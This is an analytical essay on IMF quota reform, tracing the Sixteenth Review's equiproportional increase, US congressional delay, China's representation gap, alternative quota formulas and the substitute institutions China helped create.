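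Besides quotas and the NAB, the IMF can draw on bilateral borrowing agreements, in which individual governments and central banks promise to lend to it for a few years at a time. Many of these were due to expire in 2020. In 2019 members agreed to double the NAB and replace the expiring agreements with smaller ones, which kept the IMF's lending capacity about where it was. The United States supported the plan, and Congress authorised the American part in March 2020 in the main coronavirus relief law. The larger NAB took effect at the start of 2021.

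Congress took five years to approve the 2010 reform, but it approved the NAB increase within a few months. The pandemic must have helped, though the NAB also suits the United States better than quotas do. Members earn no votes by lending through the NAB, so doubling it did not change any member's voting power in the IMF. The credit lines also expire unless members renew them, and the United States can veto their activation.

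The table compares what five members have committed through each source, in billions of SDRs. The NAB shares and bilateral loans are those the IMF listed in October 2025, and the NAB total of SDR 364 billion is the IMF's 2023 figure. The American NAB figure is approximate.

| Member | Quota | NAB credit line | Bilateral loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.0 | 56 | none |
| Japan | 30.8 | 66.9 | 19.0 |
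| China | 30.5 | 31.7 | 15.6 |
| Germany | 26.6 | 25.7 | 15.3 |
| United Kingdom | 20.2 | 18.9 | 4.0 |

Only a country's quota counts towards its votes, not the money it lends to the IMF. China has promised the IMF about SDR 47 billion in loans, roughly one and a half times its quota, and Japan has promised nearly three times its quota. Both countries could fairly say that the IMF relies on their money much more than their votes suggest.

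The NAB also removed the best opportunity to realign shares, because realignment in practice depends on a quota increase. If the IMF can raise the same money through credit lines, members that would lose share have little reason to agree to an increase.

American opposition may not have been the only obstacle, since the directors also disagreed widely on the formula and the distribution. Realignment might well have failed even if the US Treasury had wanted larger quotas. The Sixteenth Review tested this, because the Treasury wanted larger quotas by 2023.

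The resolution that closed the Fifteenth Review also set terms for the Sixteenth. It extended the deadline from December 2020 to December 2023 and called for a progress report every six months. Members were to reconsider whether quotas were large enough and to work on a new formula. The governors expected any change in shares to favour fast-growing economies, and hence probably emerging and developing countries as a group, while protecting the poorest members.

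### Why an equal percentage changes no share

If a member has quota q, all quotas add up to Q, and every quota rises by the proportion g, then:

New share = (1 + g) × q / ((1 + g) × Q) = q / Q

The factor (1 + g) cancels for an increase of any size. With the 50 percent increase, the US quota would rise from SDR 83.0 billion to 124.5 billion and China's from 30.5 billion to 45.7 billion. The US quota would still be about 2.7 times China's, although the difference between them would grow from SDR 52.5 billion to 78.8 billion.

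Voting shares would stay the same too, because basic votes now grow in step with the total.

Shares move only if members distribute part of the increase in some other way. Suppose that a fraction s of the increase follows the quota formula and the rest is equiproportional. Then:

New share = old share + (s × g / (1 + g)) × (calculated share − old share)

If total quotas had risen by 50 percent and the whole increase had followed the formula, each member's share would have moved a third of the way to its calculated share. China's calculated share was 13.4 percent in the 2020 update, so its quota share would have risen from 6.4 to 8.7 percent. If only a fifth of the increase had followed the formula, China's share would have reached 6.9 percent. The Sixteenth Review distributed none of its increase by the formula, so it left every member's share unchanged.

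By the same formula, a realignment in 2023 would not have put the American veto at risk. The US calculated share was 14.78 percent. Even if the whole 50 percent increase had followed the formula, the US quota share would have fallen only to 16.5 percent and its voting share to about 15.7 percent, still enough to block the next revision. But the United States would have had a smaller margin, and several European countries and Japan would also have lost share.

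The same algebra applies to a compute cap. If the signatories raised the permitted total and each country's allowance by half, every country would get more computing power, which might be popular, but a country with 2 percent of the old cap would still have 2 percent of the new one.

### Agreement on the money only

The Executive Board set up its committee for the Sixteenth Review in December 2019, but the committee did not meet until September 2021. It met six times through September 2023, and the Board sent the governors five progress reports. Members still came no closer to agreeing on shares. The IMF staff paper of October 2023 described their views on a new formula, and on the scope for realignment, as still significantly different.

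They had more reason to agree on money, because the bilateral loans, worth about SDR 141 billion, would expire by the end of 2024 and the IMF's lending capacity would drop if nothing replaced them. In 2023 the Treasury, by then under Janet Yellen, backed an equiproportional increase. China also wanted an increase, but asked for a realignment of shares as well.

In a compromise statement at the annual meetings that October, the chair of the IMFC called for a "meaningful quota increase" now and for work on possible approaches to realignment by June 2025, a deadline that members later missed. Staff had a proposal ready within two weeks, and the governors voted on it on 15 December, the last day allowed.

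Unlike the Fifteenth Review, the Sixteenth met its extended deadline, which members managed by leaving out the question they couldn't settle. In its summary, the IMF gave disagreement over the formula and realignment as the reason for leaving shares unchanged "at this time". A deadline can push members towards whatever they can all accept, and an equal percentage increase is the easiest distribution to accept because nobody loses share.

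The increase was meant to change where the IMF's lending capacity comes from while keeping the total at about its October 2023 level of SDR 695.8 billion. The bilateral loans would end, the NAB would shrink, and quotas would provide about 67 percent of lending capacity instead of 44 percent. The IMF can already lend roughly $1 trillion from all its sources together, although Fitzgerald writes of an "extra $1 trillion" in lending capacity.

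### Why members that wanted realignment voted yes

The resolution passed with 92.86 percent of the votes. The IMF announced only the total, so it is hard to tell which members didn't vote for the resolution. The missing 7.14 percent is more than China's voting share of 6.08 percent but less than China's and India's combined, so at least one of the two must have voted yes. By October 2025, China, India, Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Indonesia had all consented to their new quotas.

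These six countries have 15.1 percent of the votes, just enough to block a quota increase. But blocking this one would have kept their quotas smaller without changing their shares, and most governments preferred larger quotas.

Larger quotas were useful to poorer members because a member whose quota rises by 50 percent can normally borrow 50 percent more, unless the IMF tightens its loan limits. Quota money is also permanent, while the IMF has to ask its creditors to renew their loans every few years.

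The poorest members also had reason to prefer raising every quota by the same percentage to applying the quota formula, which would reduce sub-Saharan Africa's share. An equal percentage increase fully protects the poorest members' shares without the special exceptions that negotiators had to write for them in 2008 and 2010.

African governments also gained a seat on the Executive Board. Members supported a third director for sub-Saharan Africa at the October 2023 meetings, and the Board grew from 24 to 25 directors in November 2024. The new seat gave African countries another voice in the discussions and left each director with fewer countries to represent, but it added no votes. According to Yaregal, the director who represents Ethiopia speaks for 17 countries, which together have 1.40 percent of the votes.

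Another reason was the promise of a later attempt at realignment. Brazil, for example, wants votes redistributed but supports the Sixteenth Review, and in October 2025 its finance minister, Fernando Haddad, asked for concrete progress in the next one. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026), a Brazilian news report, explains that the next stage can follow only once members have approved the present one. It also suggests that realignment is stuck because countries with large shares don't want to give them up. Japan, for instance, still has a slightly larger share than China.

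By voting yes, however, countries that want realignment gave up bargaining power. They can bargain best when the IMF needs quota money, and in 2023 they agreed to a large increase without getting any share in return. The next increase may be a long way off. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF "has sufficient resources to accomplish its mission", as quoted in IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). He also wanted future reviews to start from the IMF's need for money, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). If the IMF doesn't need money, that approach gives members little reason to raise quotas, and so little chance to change shares.

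Judging by the Fifteenth Review, China, India and Brazil probably wouldn't have done better by holding out for larger shares in 2023. When members couldn't agree on quotas in that review, the IMF borrowed from them instead and shares stayed the same. A refusal in 2023 would most likely have led to another round of loans, with China and Japan among the largest lenders. China could have made a more serious threat by refusing to lend as well, but it would have risked weakening the IMF and being blamed for it.

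### Two conditions that the United States can block

After the governors' vote, no quota can rise until members with at least 85 percent of quotas consent to their increases and lenders with at least 90 percent of NAB credit consent to the cut in their credit lines. IMF (2025), a staff paper from that May, describes both thresholds as high.

The 85 percent condition follows the Eleventh Review of 1998. IMF staff argued that the Fourteenth Review had also required 85 percent in practice, because it was tied to the board amendment, and they wrote the figure directly into the new resolution.

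Without the United States, consent can come from members holding at most 82.58 percent of quotas. The realistic maximum was lower in October 2025, because Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela, which together hold nearly 1 percent of quotas, could not consent.

The United States can also block the increase through the NAB condition. By late October 2025, 38 of the 40 NAB participants had agreed to the cut. The two that hadn't, the United States and Finland, provide 16.10 percent of the credit, nearly all of it American. Finland's agreement would have raised the share of credit held by agreeing participants to about 84.5 percent.

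The 90 percent threshold was meant to speed up the cut. Under the NAB's ordinary rules, a change needs the consent of participants with 85 percent of the credit, plus each participant whose own credit line would change. Since the cut affects all 40 participants, any one of them could have stopped it. The Board therefore added a safeguard that lets the cut go ahead for those who have agreed once they hold 90 percent of the credit, while the rest keep their old credit lines. This prevents a small lender from holding everyone up, but a lender with more than 10 percent of the credit can still block the cut, so Japan could have done so too.

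Like the tie in the 2010 reform, the 85 percent condition protects the American veto from delays in Congress. If all the other members raised their quotas by half while the US quota stayed at SDR 83 billion, the US quota share would fall to 12.3 percent and its voting share to about 11.7 percent. An American administration could hardly have voted for a resolution that allowed this. Because of the condition, the other members are again waiting for Congress, this time for an increase that gives none of them a larger share.

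### The record of consents

The governors first set the deadline for consent at 15 November 2024. The Executive Board has since extended it by six months at a time.

| Date of decision | New deadline | Quotas of members that had consented (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 | 36.65 (October 2024) |
| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 | – |
| 7 November 2025 | 15 May 2026 | 72.78 (29 October 2025) |
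| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 | – |

In October 2024, when IMF staff wrote their paper for the extension, the United States was one of many members that had yet to consent. Its consent would have brought the total to just 54 percent. A year later, 132 members had consented. American consent would then have raised the total to 90.2 percent, enough to meet the first condition, and would also have met the NAB condition. So by October 2025 at the latest, the United States could have brought the whole increase into force by itself.

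Italy, Mexico, Argentina and Finland, like the United States, were missing from the IMF's list of countries that had consented to larger quotas. Their delay didn't affect the outcome, because the increase couldn't take effect without the United States and didn't require their consent once the United States agreed.

So far the delay has done the IMF little harm. Most of the bilateral lenders have extended their loans, and the six that hadn't by October 2025 reduced the IMF's lending capacity by only about 2 percent. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, acknowledged in April 2026 that it wasn't running out of money, although she wanted it to be strong enough to deter a crisis. This makes it harder to persuade Congress that the matter is urgent.

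The end of 2027 may be a more serious deadline than any of those in the table. Of the 36 lenders that had extended their bilateral loans, 29 did so only until the quota increase takes effect or until 31 December 2027, whichever comes first. If Congress hasn't acted by then, the IMF will have to ask these lenders for another extension or have less money to lend.

It is not confirmed whether the Board extended the consent deadline of 15 November 2026. A fifth extension seems very likely, because it needs only a simple majority of votes cast, and letting the deadline pass without United States consent would prevent the increase from taking effect. The governors would then need a new resolution with 85 percent of the votes to revive it, and the consents of more than 130 members would have been wasted.

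### Where American legislation stands

The Trump administration has asked Congress for the quota increase at least twice, in its budgets for fiscal years 2026 (Ranck and Smith, *BWC Backgrounder*) and 2027. The second request came in a budget that reduced gross new funding for the Treasury's international programmes by about 20 percent (Bretton Woods Committee, *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*). The administration evidently sees the IMF quota differently from ordinary foreign aid.

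The US Treasury's *Department of the Treasury International Programs* also describes the increase to Congress as an exchange of monetary assets, with no budget cost and no effect on the deficit. This returns to the accounting that Congress abandoned in 2009 and should remove one of the objections that delayed the 2010 reform.

The US quota would rise by SDR 41.5 billion and the US credit line under the NAB would fall by about SDR 9.2 billion, so the total American commitment would grow by around SDR 32 billion, or some $43 billion at the exchange rate of December 2023. The 2010 reform left the American total unchanged. It would rise this time because quotas would replace the bilateral loans. The United States made none of those loans, so it would take on part of what other countries had been lending. A sceptical member of Congress could reasonably object to this even if the budget records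 no cost.

The increase would raise China's quota but leave its shares of quotas and votes unchanged, and the IMF would stop relying on the SDR 15.6 billion that China lends it bilaterally. *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower*, a brief market summary, mentions Republican concern that the change would strengthen emerging economies such as China, but this is a weaker objection. If anything, opponents of a larger role for China should welcome an increase without realignment.

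In June 2026 French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, proposed adding the authority to the annual defence bill. Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let the US governor consent to an increase of SDR 41,497.1 million, exactly half the present quota. It also contains a list of conditions:

- The United States would have to oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the SDR basket, unless the Treasury reported that China had met several tests on exchange rates and debt relief.
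- The Treasury would need approval from Congress for smaller allocations of new SDRs than it does now, and would have to consult Congress 180 days ahead instead of 90.
- American representatives would have to press for fuller data on China's lending to other governments.

As in 2015, none of these conditions changes the quotas. Congress seems willing to use its position to get other things from the Treasury and the IMF while leaving the distribution of quotas as the governors set it.

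It is unclear whether the House adopted Hill's amendment. Even if it became law, the authority would apply only once Congress had also provided for the increase in an appropriations act, and that process was running late. The House passed its State Department spending bill in July, but Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026) reports that the House merged the bill with legislation on voter identification, which is unlikely to help it pass the Senate. On 14 October Bessent said that the administration was still working to secure approval for the Sixteenth Review. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the State Department bill on 16 November, one day after the deadline for consent. It is also unclear whether either version covers the IMF quota, but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text. The United States had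 therefore almost certainly not consented by the fifth deadline, nearly three years after its governor had been able to vote on the increase.

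## How large is China's gap, and what would close it?

China has 6.40 percent of the IMF's quotas. In the IMF's 2024 data update, which covers years up to 2022, the quota formula gives it 14.61 percent, so China is 8.2 percentage points short. Colodenco and colleagues calculated the same gap for all 190 members in their study. China's shortfall is bigger than the next fourteen combined, and India's, the second largest, is 0.9 points. For 142 members, the actual share is within 0.1 points of the formula share.

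Most of China's gap has developed since the last realignment. In an IMF table from November 2010, China's calculated share was 7.9 percent and its proposed quota share was 6.4 percent, a gap of 1.5 points. That reform raised China's quota share by 2.4 points. Over the next decade its calculated share rose by 5.5 points, to 13.4 percent in the 2020 update, so even a gain of 2.4 points every five years would not have matched that increase. The rise has since slowed to about 0.3 points a year. In September 2025 the IMF added data for 2023, which probably changed the gap by a few tenths of a point.

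### The gap under other measures

China's gap is even larger when measured against its share of world GDP, which is 18.3 percent at market exchange rates and 19.1 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP), according to Colodenco and colleagues. The table compares China with other large members. Its GDP columns come from the 2020 update, which is older but covers the same years for each country.

| Member | Quota share (%) | Calculated share, 2024 update (%) | World GDP, market rates (%) | World GDP, PPP (%) |
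|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4 | 14.8 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| China | 6.4 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Japan | 6.5 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| India | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 26.5 | 22.1 | – | – |

China's share of world GDP is similar at market rates and at PPP, so it would gain from a heavier weight on GDP under either measure. India's PPP share is more than twice its share at market rates, so the choice of measure matters much more to India. In July 2025 the finance ministers of the BRICS countries agreed on a joint position for the first time. According to VOV World (2025), a Vietnamese broadcaster, they proposed a formula using GDP, PPP and the relative value of currencies.

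The United States and Japan have larger shares of world GDP at market rates than at PPP. The American quota is too small by market rates and slightly too large by PPP. *Прагът от 15 процента*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Pogled.info, puts 2025 PPP shares at 14.8 percent for the United States and 19.6 percent for China. If those figures are right, quotas based on PPP alone would end the American veto and give China one.

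The euro-area countries and the United Kingdom hold more quota than the formula gives them, even though its openness variable favours them. European governments would gain little from either version of GDP.

The reserves variable raises China's calculated share, because China holds about a quarter of the world's reserves. The Atlantic Council objects that the United States hardly needs reserves, because in a crisis the Federal Reserve can supply dollars to everyone else. Its article also describes a proposal to count each country's carbon dioxide emissions since 1944, which would reduce the calculated shares of large emitters. That would shrink China's gap by lowering its calculated share, which China presumably does not want.

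### An increase for China alone

Members could narrow China's gap without cutting anyone's quota by creating new quota and giving all of it to China. Suppose a member starts with share s and total quotas grow by the proportion g. If the member receives the whole increase, its new share t is:

t = (s + g) / (1 + g)

Solving for g gives the growth needed to reach a chosen share:

g = (t − s) / (1 − t)

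To raise China's quota share from 6.4 to 13 percent, total quotas would have to grow by a proportion g of 0.066 divided by 0.87, or about 7.6 percent. That is roughly SDR 36 billion of new quota, all of it for China, which would more than double its present SDR 30.5 billion. Every other member would keep its quota but lose about 7 percent of its share. The American quota share would fall to 16.2 percent, still above the 15.84 percent that the United States needs for its veto.

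The same formula applies to a compute cap if no state accepts a smaller allowance. To increase one state's share from 5 to 10 percent, the signatories would have to raise the cap by 5.6 percent.

Giving China its full calculated share would take a 9.6 percent increase in total quotas. The United States would then hold 15.9 percent of quotas and a little over 15 percent of the votes, just enough to keep its veto. China's share could rise this way to about 14.9 percent before the United States lost its veto. If members instead gave China a quota share equal to its 18.3 percent share of market-rate GDP, the American quota share would drop to 15.2 percent, and China would gain a veto while the United States lost its own.

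Raising China to its calculated share would also leave little room to raise other countries' shares. If China and India both rose to their calculated shares, total quotas would have to grow by 11.1 percent, and the United States would lose its veto unless it received some of the increase, which Congress would have to approve. But if China stopped at 13 percent, India could have its full calculated share and the United States would keep its veto.

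China's quota alone could be increased even if the IMF didn't need more money. China has already promised the IMF about SDR 47 billion in loans, and it could convert SDR 36 billion of that into quota while leaving the IMF's total resources roughly unchanged. This would be harder once the Sixteenth Review's increase took effect, because all quotas would be 50 percent larger. The same increase in China's share would then take SDR 54 billion, and China would have a smaller loan commitment to convert.

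Closing the gap would be harder politically than arithmetically. The United States would keep its veto, but its margin over the veto threshold would shrink from about 1.6 points of quota share to about 0.35. After that, an increase of little more than 2 percent in other members' quotas would end the veto. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa would together hold nearly 20 percent of the votes, up from 14.1 percent, enough to block a revision. An American government that sees China as a rival might well object to that even if it kept its veto.

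India and Brazil would have the same complaint as in 2006. India's quota share would fall from 2.75 to 2.56 percent. African countries would also lose a little, but they would lose more if members applied the present formula in full.

### Moving every member to its calculated share

Moving every member to its calculated share would take far more new quota. If no quota can fall, the total has to grow until the most overrepresented member's existing quota is no more than its calculated share of the new total. Japan has 6.47 percent of quotas and a calculated share of 4.34 percent, so total quotas would have to grow by at least 49 percent, or about SDR 234 billion. The increase would have to be larger if any other member was proportionally further above its calculated share.

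The table compares this with raising China alone to 13 percent. The last column uses the calculated shares from Colodenco and colleagues.

| Member or group | Quota share now (%) | China alone rises to 13% | Every member at its calculated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.40 | 13.00 | 14.61 |
| United States | 17.43 | 16.20 | 14.78 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 26.48 | 24.61 | 22.07 |
| Japan | 6.47 | 6.01 | 4.34 |
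| India | 2.75 | 2.56 | 3.64 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.92 | 7.36 | 6.46 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.53 | 3.28 | 2.72 |

Apart from China, India is the only country or region in the table that does better in the last column than in the one before it. The United States would lose its veto, and Japan would receive nothing from a quota increase of almost half. Only 41 of the 153 emerging and developing economies would gain more than 0.01 percentage points of share. Some of the larger gains would go to rich countries. Switzerland would gain 0.68 points, more than Vietnam or Indonesia.

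The present formula is therefore a poor basis for the reform members say they want. They have promised larger shares for fast-growing economies and protection for the poorest, but using the formula would mostly raise China's share.

### The Boston University simulations

In an April 2025 Boston University study, Colodenco and colleagues tested 17 versions of the quota formula to find one that would do better. They kept the existing variables and definitions and changed only the weights, the mix of market-rate and PPP GDP, and the exponent. They applied each version to all quotas, as if members could redistribute the whole total, which they acknowledge is theoretical.

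They also set a test of political feasibility: the United States had to keep its veto, the euro area and the United Kingdom together had to keep enough votes to block a revision, and China could not gain a veto. They don't claim this arrangement is fair or permanent, but they expect the members that can block a reform to insist on it.

The test rules out some of the simplest formulas. Because China has more than 18 percent of world GDP on either measure, removing both openness and variability always gave it a veto, and so did removing variability alone. To give GDP more weight without this result, the paper drops reserves and lowers the exponent from 0.95 to about 0.90, which reduces the largest economies' shares. It fits the formula to a politically acceptable result, much as Mikesell did in 1943, but is open about this from the start.

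Their preferred version gives GDP a weight of 0.85 and variability a weight of 0.15, with PPP making up 45 percent of the GDP measure. It leaves out openness and reserves and uses an exponent of 0.903. They doubt that members would give up openness, so they also offer a version that keeps it, with a weight of 0.15, and drops variability.

The next table shows their results for the preferred formula, as percentages of all votes. It also shows what the vote shares would be if members kept today's quotas but gave basic votes a larger part of the total.

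| Member or group | Now | Present formula in full | Preferred formula in full | Basic votes at 11% | Basic votes at 14.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.50 | 13.99 | 15.03 | 15.57 | 15.01 |
| China | 6.08 | 13.84 | 14.04 | 5.75 | 5.56 |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 25.63 | 21.47 | 18.19 | 24.78 | 24.27 |
| Japan | 6.14 | 4.13 | 3.98 | 5.82 | 5.62 |
| Emerging and developing economies without China | 34.68 | 34.44 | 38.61 | 37.32 | 38.90 |
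| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8.41 | 7.03 | 7.90 | 8.90 | 9.20 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.64 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 5.74 | 6.41 |

Under the preferred formula, emerging and developing economies would have 52.7 percent of the votes, up from 40.8 percent now. China would receive two-thirds of that gain. Most of the loss would fall on Europe. The euro area and the United Kingdom would together lose 7.4 percentage points, while the United States would lose 1.5.

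Sub-Saharan Africa would gain almost nothing, and Latin America would lose half a percentage point. Colodenco and colleagues suggest guaranteeing the shares of the poorest members, or limiting how much any member can lose. The Fourteenth Review protected 53 members in this way. The countries that gain most could give up part of their increases to offset these protections.

Under the preferred formula, the United States would have 15.87 percent of quotas, only 0.03 points more than it needs to keep its veto. A single annual data update could easily erase that margin, perhaps before members had finished negotiating over the formula, which would then fail the proposal's own test. This is a serious weakness in a proposal designed around the veto. The version of the formula that keeps openness leaves a slightly larger margin of 0.14 points.

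The results also depend on members redistributing all quotas at once. If members instead raised total quotas by 50 percent and distributed only the increase by the preferred formula, China's quota share would rise from 6.4 to about 9.2 percent. The American share would be about 16.9 percent, so the United States would keep its veto for the time being.

### More basic votes

Basic votes peaked at around 16 percent of the total in the late 1950s. Colodenco and colleagues tested an increase to 11 percent, close to the 1944 level, and to 14.3 percent, the highest share at which the United States would keep its veto.

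Raising basic votes would do much more for small countries than a new formula would. If basic votes rose to 14.3 percent of the total, sub-Saharan Africa's share of the votes would rise from 4.6 to 6.4 percent, and every developing region, not counting China, would gain. The G7 countries might also find this easier to accept. They would lose 2.2 points if basic votes rose to 11 percent, compared with 9.3 points under the preferred formula.

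But China would lose votes, and so would the original BRICS countries as a group. Without China, the G-24 as a whole would gain almost nothing, because the losses of several large developing countries would offset the gains of smaller ones. Colodenco and colleagues conclude that IMF members would have to combine extra basic votes with more quota for China, through either a new formula or an ad hoc increase.

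### The Seventeenth Review

Members can next change shares in the Seventeenth Review, which the five-year rule requires them to finish by December 2028. The IMF said the options for realignment due by June 2025 would include a new quota formula. In July 2024 the G20's finance ministers offered to help advance that work, according to G20 Brazil.

In April 2025, two months before the deadline, the IMFC changed its approach. IMFC (2025) still recognised that shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy. But the ministers also agreed on the Diriyah Declaration, under which members would seek consensus in stages, starting with a set of general principles due by April 2026. In October 2025, G-24 (2025) noted the delay to the original task and supported the new date.

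The IMFC's language had also weakened. In 2024 the committee acknowledged "the urgency and importance" of realignment. In the corresponding paragraph of its October 2025 statement, it set out the aims of realignment and mentioned the work on principles, but no longer called realignment urgent.

Members met the new deadline. The Executive Board took up the Diriyah Guiding Principles on 6 April 2026, and IMFC (2026) endorsed them eleven days later as a "significant collective achievement". Under the eight published principles, reforms should be "pragmatic, gradual, transparent, inclusive, widely acceptable". Changes in quota shares should be regular and timely, reduce "representation gaps", protect the poorest members, and avoid excessive change, "whether increases or decreases", in any member's share in a single review. The principles set no formula, deadline or target for realignment.

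This last condition could matter a great deal to China, depending on what members consider excessive. The 2010 reform increased China's quota share by 60 percent, while closing the present gap would require an increase of 128 percent. If members treated the 2.4-point increase of 2010 as the most they could accept in one review, China would need four reviews to reach 14.6 percent. With a review every five years, the fourth would end in 2043. China would catch up then only if its calculated share had stopped rising. The limit on decreases protects Japan, which would lose a third of its quota share if members applied the formula in full.

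Other parts of the text may help countries that want realignment. Members have now committed to work on a new formula and to reduce the gaps, and under another principle, all members should carry out the results of completed reviews promptly. That principle seems to refer to the American delay over the Sixteenth Review.

Governments easily endorsed the same principles because each could interpret them to suit its own aims. At the same April meetings, the US Treasury called for a new formula but insisted that future reviews rest on "resource adequacy needs". G-24 (2026) welcomed the principles as an important milestone and called for "timely and meaningful progress" on the review. Bretton Woods Project (2026) saw increasing disunity and geopolitical rivalry in the largest members' statements.

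Positions had moved little by the annual meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, urged members to agree on a new formula soon, set a clear timetable and roadmap, and make a meaningful change in shares. This account comes from TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*, a Chinese news report based on a central bank release. The ministers as a group asked only that discussions go forward under the Diriyah principles.

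US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that any realignment should reflect members' relative positions in the world economy and "be based on a new quota formula", as IANS reported. That seems to rule out an ad hoc increase for China. But he thinks the IMF has enough money, so the United States could accept a new formula and still oppose the quota increase that would apply it. The governors' request named no countries and did not commit anyone to a result, although the journalist David Lawder describes the 2023 agreement as including a pledge to develop a formula that would give China, India and Brazil more votes.

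Developing countries had a somewhat different priority from China's. Nigeria's finance minister, Taiwo Oyedele, who chaired the G-24, called for a stronger voice for developing countries, "particularly the most vulnerable economies". Komolafe (2026) reports in *G-24* that he gave at least as much attention to debt and the cost of borrowing as to this call. Many of the poorest countries would gain more from extra basic votes than from a formula built around GDP, but China would lose from those extra votes. A new formula that closed China's gap would need special protection for these countries, and any share set aside for them would leave less for China unless the United States, Europe or Japan gave up more.

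## What do underrepresented members do when revision stalls?

A member with too small a share of IMF quotas can wait for the next review, press for a larger one inside the IMF, find or build a substitute, or leave. China has tried all of these except leaving. Since 2008 it has opened swap lines between its central bank and dozens of others and helped found two development banks and a reserve fund. Over the same period it has lent the IMF more money and consented to every increase in its own quota.

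Wang and Sampson (2022), in *China’s Multi-Front Institutional Strategies in International Development Finance*, divide a dissatisfied member's options into inside and outside measures. Inside an institution, the member can complain, which takes little effort, or obstruct, for example by voting against proposals. Outside it, the member can turn to another existing institution or create a new one, which is the most demanding option. Wang and Sampson found that China used several measures at once, whereas some scholars expect governments to start with the least demanding and move on only when it fails.

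Waiting does China little harm, because it has large reserves and doesn't expect to borrow from the IMF. A poorer country may lose more by waiting, since its quota also limits how much it can borrow, but it can't afford to build a substitute for the IMF.

A member that provides money can threaten to stop. Japan did this in the early 1980s, when it was the world's second-largest economy and wanted more votes in both the IMF and the World Bank. Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* describes how Japanese officials threatened to withhold contributions unless Japan got more votes.

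Leaving has a poor record. Lipscy recounts that Brazil left the League of Nations in 1926 because the League would not give it a permanent seat on its Council. The other members offered a seat that Brazil could hold as long as the Assembly kept electing it, but Brazil refused and never returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984, after failing to win more say for the countries that paid most of the budget. UNESCO did not seriously reform until 1999. If China left the IMF, it would give up a sizeable vote, though not a veto, and any claim to a larger one.

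### The substitutes and their use

The table lists the main substitutes in the order in which governments set them up.

| Arrangement | Began | Approximate size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang Mai fund (Southeast Asia, China, Japan and Korea) | 2000, pooled in 2010 | $240 billion | No known loans |
| Chinese central-bank swap lines | 2008 | Over 4 trillion yuan, or around $600 billion | Repeated drawings by several countries |
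| New Development Bank (BRICS) | Agreed in 2014 | $100 billion of authorised capital | Tens of billions of dollars in project loans |
| BRICS reserve arrangement | Agreed in 2014 | $100 billion | No known loans |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) | Founded in 2015 | $100 billion of authorised capital | Tens of billions of dollars in project loans |

The two development banks compete with the World Bank, not the IMF. China has more than a quarter of the votes in the AIIB, enough to block decisions that need a 75 percent majority. The United States has a similar veto in the IMF. But in the New Development Bank, China accepted the same share as Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, although its economy was bigger than theirs combined.

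The Chiang Mai fund and the BRICS reserve arrangement were supposed to lend foreign currency to members in a crisis, as the IMF does, but both still depend on the IMF. Brazil, for example, could draw $18 billion from the BRICS arrangement, but only $5.4 billion without an IMF programme. The Chiang Mai fund similarly requires an IMF programme for 60 percent of what a member can borrow. The lenders evidently want the IMF to set the conditions and take the blame for them. When Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it used a swap line from the US Federal Reserve instead of its Chiang Mai credit.

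Chinese swap lines have been more useful. Under a swap, two central banks exchange their currencies and reverse the exchange later, so a country short of reserves can in effect borrow yuan. Argentina and Pakistan have both relied on these lines, and in 2023 Argentina used yuan to make payments it owed the IMF. In that case the swap line helped a debtor keep up with its IMF payments but did not replace the IMF.

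### Did the delayed reform cause the new institutions?

In June 2015 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, blamed China's decision to set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank on the US Congress's failure to approve the IMF's 2010 reform. The BRICS governments had made a similar connection a year earlier, when they used the declaration that announced their own bank and reserve fund to complain that the reform still hadn't taken effect.

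The timing of the delay in IMF quota reform fits some of the new institutions better than others. Asian governments started the Chiang Mai fund after the crisis of 1997–98, when many of them resented the IMF's conditions. China opened its first swap line two years before members agreed on the 2010 reform. BRICS leaders asked their finance ministers to study a joint bank in March 2012, when the reform's target date was still more than six months away. China proposed the AIIB in October 2013, a year after members missed that date, so the delay could have contributed to its decision.

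But an infrastructure bank is an odd response to a small IMF quota. Wang and Sampson studied Chinese speeches at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank from the 1990s to 2021, and interviewed people who had worked at both. They found four lasting complaints. China objected to intrusive lending rules, especially on environmental and social safeguards, and to the decline in infrastructure lending. It also wanted more votes and thought donors dominated both banks. The IMF reform would not have addressed any of these complaints, because it changed votes only in the IMF.

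China had other reasons to found the AIIB. It had reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad, and the bank gave it a prominent role in Asia. China also kept the bank going after the IMF reform took effect in January 2016, although governments seldom close a bank they have recently funded.

The delay probably did most to encourage the BRICS reserve arrangement, whose founders complained about the IMF in the document that announced it. The delay may have mattered less to China in creating the AIIB than to the other countries that joined. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain, Germany and France all did. Washington could not easily argue that China should work through existing institutions while Congress was blocking a larger Chinese share in the IMF.

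### Lipscy's theory of outside options

Lipscy draws on the economics of competition between firms to explain why some international institutions quickly give rising members more influence while others resist for decades. He argues that a dissatisfied member with good alternatives to an institution can credibly threaten to take its money and business elsewhere, so the other members have to accommodate it or watch the institution decline. The threat is weak when the alternatives are poor, and the original distribution of power can then last a long time.

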